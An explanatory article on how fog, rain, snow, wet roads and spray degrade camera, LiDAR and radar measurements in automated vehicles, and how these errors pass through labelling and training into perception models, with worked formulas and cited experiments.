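# How bad weather and degraded sensors affect vehicle training data and the perception models learned from it

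## How do a vehicle's recordings become a perception model?

A connected and automated vehicle drives itself at least in part and exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside units or a server. To drive, it needs to know what is around it, such as where the other cars are, which way a cyclist is heading, and whether an object at the kerb is a person or a post. It gets this information from a perception model, which is a neural network. Engineers train the network on many recordings from real vehicles, with the objects already marked, rather than writing its rules by hand. They adjust it until its output agrees with the marks, so errors in the recordings or the marks can end up in the model. Fog, rain, snow, road dirt and a knocked sensor all change the recordings, and can therefore affect the model long after the drive.

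### What the three sensors measure

A camera's lens focuses light from the scene onto an array of light-sensitive elements. These elements cannot tell colours apart, so a colour filter sits on top of the array, and an image signal processor turns the raw readings into a picture (*Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). Each pixel records the colour and brightness of the light arriving from one direction, but not the distance to its source, so software has to infer depth from the picture. According to *SARFusion* (2026), this inference is weakest for distant, partly hidden or weakly textured objects. In clear daylight, a camera is the best of the three sensors at recording the details that identify an object, such as its edges, the lettering on a sign or the colour of a traffic light.

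A LiDAR fires laser pulses a few nanoseconds long and times their reflections. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, gives the distance as R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ the round-trip time, so an echo after half a microsecond means an object 75 metres away. The sensor repeats this in thousands of directions, and each scan yields a point cloud, a set of 3D points that each have an intensity. The receiver also has to distinguish the echo from sunlight. Guo's model counts a return only if the pulse reaches five times the background noise, so a fainter echo produces no point. In clear weather the measured positions are very accurate. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) list an accuracy of two centimetres for the LiDAR used in *nuScenes*, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. The points become sparser with distance, and an object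 in that dataset can carry 12,000 points at 3 metres but at most about 100 at 80 metres. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) stress in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that most of the space around the car contains no points. The points that do exist come in no fixed order or number.

An automotive radar transmits chirps, which are short radio sweeps of steadily rising frequency, typically near 77 gigahertz. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance to the object. *Diffusion-Based mmWave Radar Point Cloud Enhancement Driven by Range Images* (2025) gives the relation as r = Δf·c/2S, where r is the distance, Δf is the frequency difference, c is the speed of light and S is the slope of the chirp. If the chirp climbs 20 megahertz per microsecond, an object at 75 metres produces a difference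 of 10 megahertz. The radar uses the Doppler effect to find the object's speed by comparing successive chirps, and it finds the object's direction by comparing the signals across its antennas, as *RadarXFormer* (2026) describes.

Radar measures direction poorly. Its angular resolution is λ/(N_T·N_R·d·cos θ), where λ is the wavelength, N_T and N_R are the numbers of transmitting and receiving antennas, d is the antenna spacing and θ is the viewing angle. With three transmitters, four receivers and a spacing of half a wavelength, a radar can separate objects only if they are almost ten degrees apart, which is more than eight metres at a distance of 50 metres. Newer "4D" radars use more antennas and also resolve height. In the last processing step, software keeps the peaks that stand out from the noise and converts them into points. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu,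 Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that this discards weak responses before any learning starts. Few points remain. In nuScenes, an object has at most about 40 radar returns at 10 metres and 10 at 50 metres. But radar reaches 200 metres or more, and it measures speed directly, though only the part of the motion toward or away from the sensor, so a car crossing at a right angle has almost no Doppler speed.

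As a first approximation, the camera identifies objects, the LiDAR measures their shape and the radar measures their speed. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) tested part of this by sorting some 400,000 labelled objects from three public datasets according to whether the camera, the LiDAR or both had led to a detection. Only the camera led to a detection for 16.8% of traffic cones, nearly six times the rate for trucks. Camera-only detections were most common at 10 to 30 metres, a range where designers usually rely on the LiDAR. So when weather weakens one sensor, detection will probably suffer more for some kinds of object than for others.

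### One frame, from the road to the model and back

nuScenes is old by the standards of this field, but researchers still train and test on it, and its makers wrote down how a frame came into being. A small electric car drives through Boston with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR that spins 20 times a second. This set of sensors, with their positions, orientations and fields of view, is the car's sensor rig. When the LiDAR beam sweeps past the centre of a camera's view, it triggers that camera's exposure, so that the image and the points belong to nearly the same instant. The cameras run at only 12 frames a second, which leaves some scans without an image. The car stores all of this in a log, with timestamps and its own position.

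Most of what a vehicle records never reaches a model. Caesar and colleagues started with 15 hours of selected driving and picked out by hand 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds that they considered interesting, including busy intersections, construction sites, jaywalkers and ambulances. A commercial fleet records too much to select by hand. *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) puts the output of a single vehicle at 20 to 40 terabytes a day, nearly all of it ordinary traffic. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for software triggers that decide on board, during recording, what to keep. A trigger can be a rule on a raw signal, such as a threshold that indicates a crash. It can also fire when a model recognises a particular kind of object, or when the vehicle's behaviour differs from what its software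 predicted. More elaborate triggers keep a scene if the existing dataset has little like it.

The next step is labelling. In nuScenes, annotators took two frames per second from the chosen scenes and drew a 3D box around each object in 23 classes that had at least one LiDAR or radar point on it, giving its position, size and heading. This work is slow and expensive, and companies now leave much of it to auto-labellers, large models that run on servers after the drive. The labels they produce, called pseudo-labels, are then used for training. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2025) warns that auto-labellers make mistakes in unpredictable places, so human review of their labels is slow too.

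Engineers then divide the labelled frames into three sets. The largest is for training, the second is for tuning choices during development, and the third is held back for the final test. Consecutive frames from one drive should not be split between the training and test sets, because the test would then contain near copies of frames the model was trained on. In training, the network predicts boxes for a frame, a formula measures how far they are from the labels, and an optimiser slightly changes the network's weights to reduce the difference. This process repeats millions of times. It measures error only against the labels, not against what was actually on the street.

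A model that does well on the test must also be small enough to run in a car. Waymo, the robotaxi company, trains models too large for a vehicle and then trains smaller ones to imitate them, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The fleet runs the smaller models and produces the next recordings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that automated systems and rider feedback flag moments that went badly, auto-labellers categorise the data, and engineers retrain the model and check it in simulation before a safety review. This process can only correct failures that a person or an automated system has flagged.

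A perception model can learn from many vehicles in two ways. In central pooling, the vehicles upload their recordings and a server trains one model on all of them. In federated learning, each vehicle (a "client") trains a model on its own recordings and sends only the model update to a server. The server combines the updates into a shared model and sends it back to the vehicles.

### How to score a detector

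The most common task in this field is 3D object detection, in which a model names each object's class and puts a box around it in space. If a stretch of road has ten cars and the detector reports ten boxes, eight on separate cars and two on a hedge, it has missed two cars. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Recall is the share of real cars that the detector found, also 8 out of 10. The two can differ. With six false alarms instead of two, precision would drop to 8 out of 14, or 57%, while recall would stay at 80%.

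Every box also comes with a confidence score, and engineers choose a cut-off below which they discard boxes. If the two false alarms have the lowest scores, keeping only the six most confident boxes gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%. Each cut-off gives its own pair of values, and average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that joins them. *ViCo3D* (2026) notes that this single number reflects both kinds of error. Here precision stays at 100% until recall reaches 80%, where the curve ends because no cut-off can recover the two missed cars, so AP is 0.80. If the two false alarms had the highest scores instead, the same ten boxes would have an AP of 0.64 under the convention in *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025), which uses the best precision available at or above each level of recall. AP is therefore lower when a detector is more confident in its false alarms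 than in its correct boxes. The mean of AP over all object classes is called mAP.

These measures depend on what counts as "found". One common rule is to divide the volume that the predicted and true boxes share by the total volume they cover, and to require at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. This is strict enough that a perfectly sized box for a car 1.8 metres wide, placed half a metre too far to one side, scores 0.57 and counts as both a false alarm and a missed car. Caesar and colleagues instead compared the centres of the boxes and averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, because even a small shift can leave a pedestrian's narrow box with no overlap at all. An AP from one benchmark therefore cannot be compared directly with an AP from another.

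### Domain shift, and where the weather comes in

A model's test score applies to data like its test data. Domain shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection...*, Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a shift by running four detectors trained on nuScenes on LiDAR recordings from a bicycle in Munich. The mAP ranged from 48.4 to 63.5. The detectors handled cars tolerably well but did poorly on pedestrians, with an AP between 27.9 and 51.8, partly because poles and shrubs seen from a low sensor produce clusters of points that resemble standing people. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, raised the mAP of all four detectors to between 71.8 and 77.2.

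The test set was small, with 86 frames from three short recordings. The sensor height, LiDAR type, city and mix of road users had also all changed at once, so the experiment measures the total loss in performance from the move but not how much each change contributed. Comparisons between clear and foggy data have the same problem whenever the foggy data also come from other roads or another car.

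Weather causes a domain shift even when the vehicle itself is unchanged. It affects the measurements, the labels and the choice of what gets recorded. Droplets and flakes scatter light, which dims the real echoes and adds false ones. Under the nuScenes labelling rule, a car gets no box if no LiDAR or radar point falls on it, even though it is still there. Caesar and colleagues planned their routes for sun, rain and clouds, but not for fog or snow, and the 19.4% of their labelled frames that show rain reflect which scenes they picked as much as how often it rained. Recording triggers can have a similar effect, because a trigger that fires only when the on-board model recognises a cyclist will miss any cyclist hidden from that model by fog.

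Fog can harm a model twice, first through its training labels and later through its sensor input. For example, a fleet might record a foggy morning on which a parked car 60 metres away returns five LiDAR points instead of fifty, and the auto-labeller misses it. Training then penalises the network each time it reports a car at that spot, and its weights drift toward treating small clusters of points as background. The model keeps this bias in all weather, so it might miss a car even on a sunny day, when distance alone has thinned the points. A year later, a vehicle with this model drives into fog, and a real car ahead returns only five points. A model trained on correct labels might still have detected the car, but this one has learned to ignore that pattern. Better labels would fix the training but could not restore the missing LiDAR returns, and a better sensor would do little to correct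 the weights.

How much of a labelling error passes into the model is less certain than the example suggests. Finkbeiner and colleagues fine-tuned four detectors on auto-labels that reached an mAP of only 63.9 against human labels, and all four detectors ended up better than those labels. A network can average out scattered mistakes. Fog is likely to produce more systematic ones, because it repeatedly hides distant, faint objects, and there is less reason to expect these mistakes to cancel out. Testing can also fail to reveal them. If the test labels miss the same objects, a detector's correct detection of a hidden car counts as a false alarm and lowers its average precision.

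## What do fog, rain and snow do to camera images and LiDAR scans?

Cameras and LiDARs both depend on light, which fog, rain and snow scatter and absorb. A car that returns fifty LiDAR points in clear air might return only five in fog. The extinction coefficient, b, describes much of the damage to both sensors' data. It is the rate per metre at which the weather removes light from a beam, so the fraction that remains after d metres is exp(−b·d). If b is 0.01 per metre, a beam loses about 1% of its light in each metre, 39% over 50 metres, and 39% of the remainder over the next 50.

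Weather services describe fog by its visibility instead. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a simulated driving dataset, uses the common definition of visibility as the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of the contrast it has in clear air. Because exp(−3) is about 0.05, visibility is roughly 3/b. The dataset's light, moderate and dense fogs have coefficients of 0.018, 0.030 and 0.060 per metre, giving visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. The thinnest fog, as meteorologists define it, has a visibility of one kilometre and a coefficient of 0.003 per metre.

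### What fog does to a camera image

Fog removes part of the light that travels from an object to the lens and puts scattered daylight in its place. Koschmieder's law describes both effects for each pixel. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use it in this form:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−b·d)

Here I is a pixel's brightness in fog, J is the brightness it would have in clear air, and d is the distance to the object in that pixel. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that gets through the fog. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog itself, which comes from daylight that the droplets scatter into the lens. For a very distant object, t is close to zero, so the pixel's brightness is close to A whatever the object is.

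In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, b is about 0.030 per metre, so the transmission over 50 metres is exp(−1.5), or 0.22. If a dark car at that distance has a brightness of 0.1 in clear air, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the road around it 0.5 and the fog 0.8, the fog lightens the car to 0.64 and the road to 0.73. The difference between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.09, which is 22% of its clear-air value. In an image with 256 brightness levels, it falls from 102 levels to 23. At 100 metres it would be 5 levels, which is not much more than the noise of many cameras.

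Given b, A and d, software could solve the equation for J and restore the contrast. But this requires dividing by t, which also multiplies the camera's noise by 4.5 at 50 metres and by 20 at 100 metres. The restored image of a nearby car can therefore be fairly clean, while that of a distant car is mostly noise.

In fog, colour fades at the same rate as brightness contrast. Fog droplets are larger than the wavelength of visible light, so they scatter all colours about equally, whereas air molecules scatter blue most. Mohamed and Huang checked this on more than 2,000 daytime fog images from two public datasets. The average atmospheric light was almost perfectly grey in one dataset, with red, green and blue values of 0.637, 0.637 and 0.638. In the other, blue was slightly higher than red, at 0.885 against 0.854. A red car at 50 metres therefore looks greyer and keeps only 22% of the difference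 between its red and blue values.

The law assumes uniform fog and even daylight. Drifting fog banks break the first assumption, and headlights at night break the second.

### How fog weakens the echo from a solid object

A LiDAR supplies its own light, and that light has to cross the fog twice. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, write the peak power of the echo from a solid object at distance R as

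P ∝ ρ·exp(−2bR)/R²

where ρ is the reflectivity of the surface. The factor 1/R² applies in clear air too, because light reflected from a rough surface spreads out on its way back. The fog contributes the exponential, and the 2 in it stands for the round trip. In the example fog, an object at 50 metres returns exp(−3) of its clear-air echo, or about 5%.

How much fog shortens the range depends on how much stronger the clear-air echo is than the background noise. Suppose a target is just detectable at 200 metres in clear air. In fog, it is just detectable at the distance R where exp(−2bR)/R² = 1/200², or R·exp(bR) = 200. With b = 0.030, R is about 48 metres. The target is then about four times closer, which would strengthen its echo 17-fold in clear air, but the fog cancels that gain.

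The same calculation gives the following values for other fogs and for a darker target that the LiDAR can detect only up to 50 metres away in clear air.

| Visibility | b per metre | Camera contrast left at 50 m | Pulse energy left at 50 m | Range of a target detectable at 200 m in clear air | Range of a target detectable at 50 m in clear air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.003 | 86% | 74% | 134 m | 44 m |
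| 300 m | 0.010 | 61% | 37% | 85 m | 35 m |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 22% | 5% | 48 m | 24 m |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 5% | 0.25% | 31 m | 18 m |

Even the thinnest fog that meets the official definition cuts the longer range by a third. In thick fog, the range for a bright target falls to around half the visibility, so a person looking through the windscreen may see a vehicle that the LiDAR misses. A stronger laser helps much less in fog than in clear air. Doubling the pulse energy would extend the clear-air range from 200 to 283 metres. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, it would extend the range only from 48 to 55 metres, and ten times the energy would extend it to 72 metres.

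These figures rest on two assumptions. One is that fog attenuates the LiDAR's light as much as it attenuates visible light. Visibility describes only visible light, while many automotive LiDARs use near-infrared light at about 905 nanometres. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, cite laboratory measurements in which attenuation did not depend on wavelength between 600 and 1,500 nanometres once visibility was below 500 metres. The measurement chamber was very small, but the result is consistent with fog looking grey in camera images.

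The other, shakier assumption is that the noise floor is fixed, meaning that fog changes the echo but not the weakest echo the sensor can detect. In their own tests, Bijelic and colleagues found that targets vanished from the scan before their intensity had dropped to the sensor's minimum noise level. The calculated ranges are therefore probably too long, and the main reason is likely the light that fog reflects back to the sensor.

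### Why a LiDAR reports fog as an object

Each fog droplet scatters a little of the laser pulse straight back to the sensor. This backscatter follows nearly the same formula as the echo from a solid object. The power returned by fog at distance r is proportional to β·exp(−2br)/r², where the backscattering coefficient β measures how much light each metre of fog sends back. The receiver adds up these contributions over the length of the pulse. Fog very close to the sensor contributes nothing, because the laser beam and the receiver's field of view do not yet overlap there. According to Hahner and colleagues, they overlap fully less than two metres from the sensor. Just beyond that, the fog echo rises steeply, peaks within a few metres of the car and then fades.

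In fog, a LiDAR receiver measures the sum of a broad bump from nearby fog and a sharp peak from the object. Many LiDARs keep only the strongest peak for each pulse. If the bump is higher than the peak from the object, the sensor discards that peak and records a point in mid-air a few metres away.

Fog close to the sensor has a much stronger echo, relative to a wall's, when the wall is far away. With b again at 0.030, fog at 4 metres is 12.5 times closer than a wall at 50 metres, which strengthens its relative echo by a factor of 156. Its light also avoids 46 metres of fog in each direction, which adds another factor of 16. The wall has to reflect about 2,500 times as much of the pulse as the fog does to produce the stronger echo. A wall at 10 metres has to reflect only about 9 times as much.

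This explains why false points can appear on only one side of a road. Hahner and colleagues show a scan of a foggy road with a hill on the left and open land behind a guardrail on the right, recorded with a Velodyne HDL-64E, a spinning LiDAR with 64 laser channels. The false points form a half circle on the open side only, because the hillside is close enough for its echo to be stronger than the fog's. The number of false points therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the weather, and a car on an open motorway will record more of them than the same car in a narrow street.

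In a LiDAR that records one point per pulse, a false point caused by fog often replaces a true one. The scan may contain nearly as many points as in clear weather, but with some of them a few metres from the car instead of on the real objects, so counting the points would not reveal the error. Fog adds a point without removing another only where the pulse would have gone into open sky.

Some LiDARs also report the last echo of each pulse, which is more likely to come from a solid object. The HDL-64E's last echoes contain fewer false points, but Hahner and colleagues still found a significant number. If the object's echo is too weak to detect, even the last echo comes from the fog.

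### What measurements in fog show

Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often the fog echo is the stronger one. Commercial LiDARs output only finished points, so the group used an in-house sensor that stores each pulse's entire received signal in one-nanosecond steps. They parked one to three cars 10 to 20 metres away in an outdoor car park, blew artificial fog between them and the sensor, and recorded 7,527 frames. Scans of the same scenes without fog gave the true position of every surface.

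In moderate fog, the object's peak kept between 40% and 70% of its clear-air intensity, but it was the strongest peak in only 26.4% of the laser directions that pointed at a car. In the hardest condition, with less than 40% of the intensity left, the share was 11.6%. Keeping the three strongest peaks instead of one raised these shares to 65.8% and 34.9%. The moderate fog result shows that backscatter does more harm than attenuation at these short distances, because echoes at half strength would be easy to detect if nothing competed with them.

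The detector type may add to the effect. This LiDAR counts single photons, and after a detector element registers a photon from the fog, it cannot register another for a short time, possibly while photons from the car are arriving. The percentages do not carry over directly to natural fog, because this fog came from a machine and lay in patches in front of the cars.

Two earlier studies used the fog chamber of the French research centre CEREMA, which can hold a chosen visibility over about 30 metres. Bijelic and colleagues tested four LiDARs in it, all at 905 nanometres: the Velodyne HDL-64S2 and HDL-64S3D and the Ibeo LUX and LUX HD. A person carried a board with 90% reflectivity away from the sensors until no points from it remained in the scan. When visibility was below 40 metres, all four lost the board at less than 25 metres. This agrees well with the formula, which reduces the two Velodynes'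 specified range of 120 metres (for a target with 80% reflectivity) to about 22 metres at a visibility of 40 metres.

Dark surfaces are much harder to detect in fog than the formula suggests. In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020) filled the chamber with dense fog, let it clear slowly and recorded the distances measured by a 903-nanometre Velodyne UltraPuck set to report only the strongest echo. For a board with 5% reflectivity at 15 metres, the measured distances were at first far too short. They rose as the fog thinned, but reached the true value only at a visibility of 77 metres. Given the UltraPuck's specified range of 200 metres at 80% reflectivity, and assuming a fixed noise floor, it should have detected this board at a visibility of about 37 metres. Between those two visibilities the readings were still too short, probably because the board's echo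 was strong enough to detect but weaker than the fog's.

In the same experiment, a car's number plate, which reflects light straight back to its source, appeared first, and the tyres and windows appeared last. Li and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their measurements, and it predicts that detecting surfaces as dark as tyres requires a visibility of 80 metres when they are 10 metres away and 99 metres when they are 15 metres away. Traffic signs 15 metres away were fully present at a visibility of only 15 metres, although the fog had removed more than 99% of the light on the round trip. Most of the few points that a car returns in fog will therefore tend to lie on the plate and other reflective parts rather than across its whole shape. A detector that learned to recognise cars from complete outlines has little to recognise them by in such a scan.

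How well a LiDAR works in fog depends on droplet size and the sensor model as well as visibility. At about 13 metres of visibility, all four LiDARs tested by Bijelic and colleagues did worse in fog with small droplets than in fog with large ones. Once visibility reached 36 metres, the two Ibeo models, the LUX and the LUX HD, detected every object in the test scene, while the Velodynes still had trouble with the farther ones. The LUX HD, which has a modified lens and a tinted cover meant for dusty farm work, recorded less clutter than the standard LUX.

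Bijelic and colleagues also found that the HDL-64S3D's automatic laser power setting averaged level 5 of 7 in fog. They suspect that the control software mistakes the bright clutter near the car for a good echo and therefore doesn't raise the power further. Setting the power and noise threshold by hand and using several echoes increased the range by a few metres in total.

The LiDARs tested in the chamber are old designs, and newer sensors may suppress nearby clutter better. However, the sensor in *Fog-FWL* is recent, and its raw signals contain the same strong fog echo. Software can choose among the peaks better, but only if the sensor outputs them.

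### Rain, wet roads and spray

Rain usually holds more water than fog but lets more light through, because its water is in fewer, larger drops. Extinction depends on the total area that the drops present to the beam. If droplets 10 micrometres wide merge into drops one millimetre wide, each drop combines a million droplets, and the total area shrinks by a factor of 100. Extinction also rises less than proportionally with the rain rate. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) models it as proportional to the rain rate to the power 0.64, so doubling the rain rate raises extinction by about 56%.

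A single raindrop is also large enough to appear in the data. In a camera image it becomes a streak, since a drop two millimetres wide falls at roughly six metres a second and covers about six centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. In a LiDAR scan a nearby drop can become a separate false point. *REHEARSE-3D* (Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues, 2025) provides high-resolution LiDAR scans of artificial rain by day and night, with each point labelled as rain or another class, such as car, pedestrian or road. Rain also affects LiDAR intensity in the same way as fog, but more mildly. In real rain scans from the Boreas dataset, intensities drop with distance and backscatter raises them slightly, according to *ReaLiTy and LADS* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026). Drops on the lens or the LiDAR's cover also cause blur and blocked beams.

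Much of the harm comes from water already on the road. Dry asphalt is rough and scatters a little of each LiDAR pulse back to the sensor. A film of water makes the road more like a mirror, reflecting more light forward, away from the car, especially at shallow angles. For a LiDAR two metres above the road, the standard equations for reflection at a water surface give a loss of about 30% of the light at 10 metres and two thirds at 30 metres, before it reaches the asphalt. Light scattered back from the asphalt loses more when it crosses the water surface again.

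Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, examined road wetness in Seeing Through Fog, a dataset of real bad-weather drives recorded with a Velodyne HDL-64 at 905 nanometres. They concluded that wet roads, rather than airborne particles, are the main cause of missing road points. Half a millimetre of water was enough to remove much of the road surface from one of their motorway scans. Such a gap is hard for a perception model to interpret, because a pit or a black car can also leave one.

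Li and colleagues note that a thin film of water weakens a surface's diffuse reflection, which makes the surface look darker and shortens the distance at which a LiDAR can detect it. A wet surface that squarely faces the sensor is an exception because it reflects the pulse straight back. Bijelic and colleagues used wet boards that faced the sensor this way, and warn that dry boards might have disappeared at shorter distances. On a wet road, reflections of headlights and signs can hide the painted lines from a camera.

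Spray combines the problems of fog and rain. Tyres throw up a dense cloud of fine droplets that trails behind the vehicle. Because the droplets are small, the cloud has high extinction and can hide the vehicle from a camera behind it. In a LiDAR scan, the cloud can look like a solid object about the size of a vehicle, moving along the road at traffic speed. This makes it harder to filter out than falling rain, whose false points are scattered and rarely appear in the same place twice. The amount of spray depends as much on traffic and vehicle speed as on the weather, and spray can persist after the rain has stopped.

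### Falling and blowing snow

Fog dims every laser beam a little, while snow spoils some beams completely and leaves many untouched. In their work on snowfall, Hahner and colleagues treat each flake as a small opaque ball that blocks part of a beam. The flake reflects its share of the pulse, and the rest travels on to the target. The received signal is a series of echoes, each proportional to the fraction of the beam that the object covers and to 1/R², where R is the distance to the object. The sensor keeps the strongest echo, as it does in fog.

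A flake can produce that echo while covering very little of the beam. Suppose a flake 3 metres from the sensor covers 1% of the beam, and the rest hits an equally reflective car at 30 metres. The flake is ten times closer, which makes up for its hundredfold smaller area, so the two echoes are about equally strong. A slightly larger flake would replace the car with a false point. With a smaller one, the sensor still measures the right distance to the car, but at a slightly lower intensity.

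The false points that snow adds to LiDAR scans cluster around the vehicle. *DSOR* (2021), which presents a filter for removing them, cites measurements in which the chance of detecting a snowflake followed a log-normal curve with distance. It rose quickly to a peak near the sensor, then fell gradually. At very short range the beam is narrow and contains few flakes, and at long range their echoes are too weak to detect.

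It is less settled how much snow dims the beams that miss the larger flakes. Anand and colleagues compared simulated snow scans with real ones from CADC, a Canadian winter driving dataset. The real scans had a clearly different spread of intensities on cars, poles, plants and road, which they attribute to attenuation that the physical simulation did not capture. But the simulation used a generic LiDAR, while the real scans came from a particular product with its own intensity scale, so some of the difference may be unrelated to snow.

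Moving vehicles make matters worse by stirring up loose snow. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes winter tests in Finland and Sweden with an Ouster OS1-64, a spinning LiDAR with 64 channels. Turbulent snow from the test car and the car ahead left the scan empty toward the front and rear, except for a few noise points near the sensor. The gap in front is a problem because the vehicle ahead is usually the one that matters most. A cloud of powder can evidently block light without producing many points, so the number of false points is a poor guide to how much of the view is lost.

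Snow on the ground hides lane markings from both sensors. It removes the contrast between white paint and dark asphalt in camera images, and the difference in intensity that LiDAR could use to find the lines. Snow that settles on cars and kerbs changes their shapes. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) points out that simulations mostly cover snow in the air and leave these changes out.

Heavy snowfall can degrade camera images more than fog does. *Beyond the Camera* (Chowdhury, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) divided real bad-weather drives from the DSERT-RoLL dataset into 300 clips of 2.5 seconds and checked whether each camera clip had enough contrast to show a scene. All 13 clips in heavy snow failed, compared with two of the other 287, which included fog, rain and light snow. The 13 clips come from only two drives, and low contrast alone doesn't establish whether the snow was in the air or on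 the lens.

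## How far does radar escape the weather?

Automotive radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 3.9 millimetres. A large raindrop is about that wide, but a typical fog droplet is several hundred times smaller. Fog therefore hardly affects radar, while heavy rain noticeably weakens its signal.

### How much of the signal gets through

Fog weakens light mainly by scattering it, but its droplets scatter almost none of a radar wave. The small loss in radar is mostly absorption, which depends on how much water the air holds, not on the size of the droplets. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes standard formulas for such losses in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB halves a signal, and 10 dB leaves a tenth of it.

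The ITU's *Attenuation due to clouds and fog* (2023) says thick fog, with a visibility of 50 metres, contains about half a gram of water per cubic metre. At 77 gigahertz and 10 °C, the ITU's formula gives a loss of 1.6 dB per kilometre in such fog. A radar signal travelling to a car 100 metres away and back loses 0.3 dB to the fog, which leaves 93% of its power. A LiDAR pulse would keep about six millionths of its light over the same distance.

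For rain, the ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005) uses the formula

γ = k·r^α

where γ is the loss in dB per kilometre and r is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. At 77 gigahertz, k is 1.132 and α is 0.7177 for horizontally polarised waves, and the values for vertically polarised waves are 1.128 and 0.7073. Heavy rain of 25 millimetres per hour then costs 11.4 or 11.0 dB per kilometre. Over 100 metres and back, that is 2.2 or 2.3 dB, which leaves about 60% of the echo.

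Losing 40% of the echo reduces a radar's range by much less than 40%. The beam is much wider than a car, so its energy spreads out both on the way to the car and on the way back, and the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. A target therefore needs to be only slightly closer to make up for a large loss in the echo. If the radar can detect a target out to a range R₀ in clear air, its range R in rain satisfies 40·log₁₀(R₀/R) = 2γR, where γ is the one-way attenuation in dB per metre. The table applies this equation to several kinds of weather. Its figure for snow comes from *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*.

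| Weather | Loss per km | Echo left at 100 m | Range of a target detectable at 100 m in clear air | Range of a target detectable at 200 m in clear air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog, visibility 50 m | 1.6 dB | 93% | 98 m | 193 m |
| Rain, 7 mm per hour | 4.5 dB | 81% | 95 m | 182 m |
| Snow, 10 mm per hour | 6 dB | 76% | 94 m | 177 m |
| Rain, 25 mm per hour | 11.2 dB | 60% | 89 m | 162 m |
| Rain, 100 mm per hour | 30 dB | 25% | 77 m | 128 m |

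In the same thick fog, a LiDAR that can just detect a target at 200 metres in clear air can detect it only within 31 metres. Rain is different because raindrops block radar waves about as well as they block light. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) modelled both sensors over 200 metres in rain of 7 and 25 millimetres per hour. The radar lost more signal than the LiDAR, though neither lost much. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* reports the opposite, with losses in heavy rain of 10 dB per kilometre for radar and 35 for a 905-nanometre LiDAR. But it ties the LiDAR figure to a visibility below 500 metres, which is more typical of fog than of rain at this rate, so the modelled comparison is probably more accurate.

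### Raindrops as false targets

Raindrops also reflect some of the radar's energy straight back. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) explains that an object's echo therefore has to stand out from the rain's echo as well as from the receiver's noise. The beam widens with distance and takes in more rain, so the rain's echo falls with the square of the distance, while a car's falls with the fourth power. When the distance doubles, the ratio of the car's echo to the echo from the rain around it drops to a quarter of what it was.

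This matters most for objects that reflect little radar energy. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* describes simulations in which backscatter from heavy rain degraded the signal from small targets such as pedestrians.

*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) tested a radar on a stand in dry conditions, rain and fog. The radar detected raindrops out to about 5 metres in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain. It recorded the most points on a passing vehicle in dry conditions, slightly fewer in light rain and fog, and the fewest in heavy rain. The echoes from the rain clustered around a speed of zero. To a radar on a moving car, rain would seem to approach at about the car's speed, as every stationary object does, so the radar could distinguish rain from a moving vehicle more easily than from a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. Spray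 from other vehicles can also cause false detections, according to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021).

### What radar gives up in exchange

The long wavelength that carries radar through fog also makes its angular resolution coarse. *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) provides 35,000 frames from South Korean roads, recorded with a 4D radar, two LiDARs and several cameras. The radar divides its view into one-degree steps, each 0.9 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres, or half the width of a car. In one frame, the strongest echoes come from a car's wheels and not its body. Radar images are so hard for people to read that the annotators drew their boxes on the LiDAR point clouds instead.

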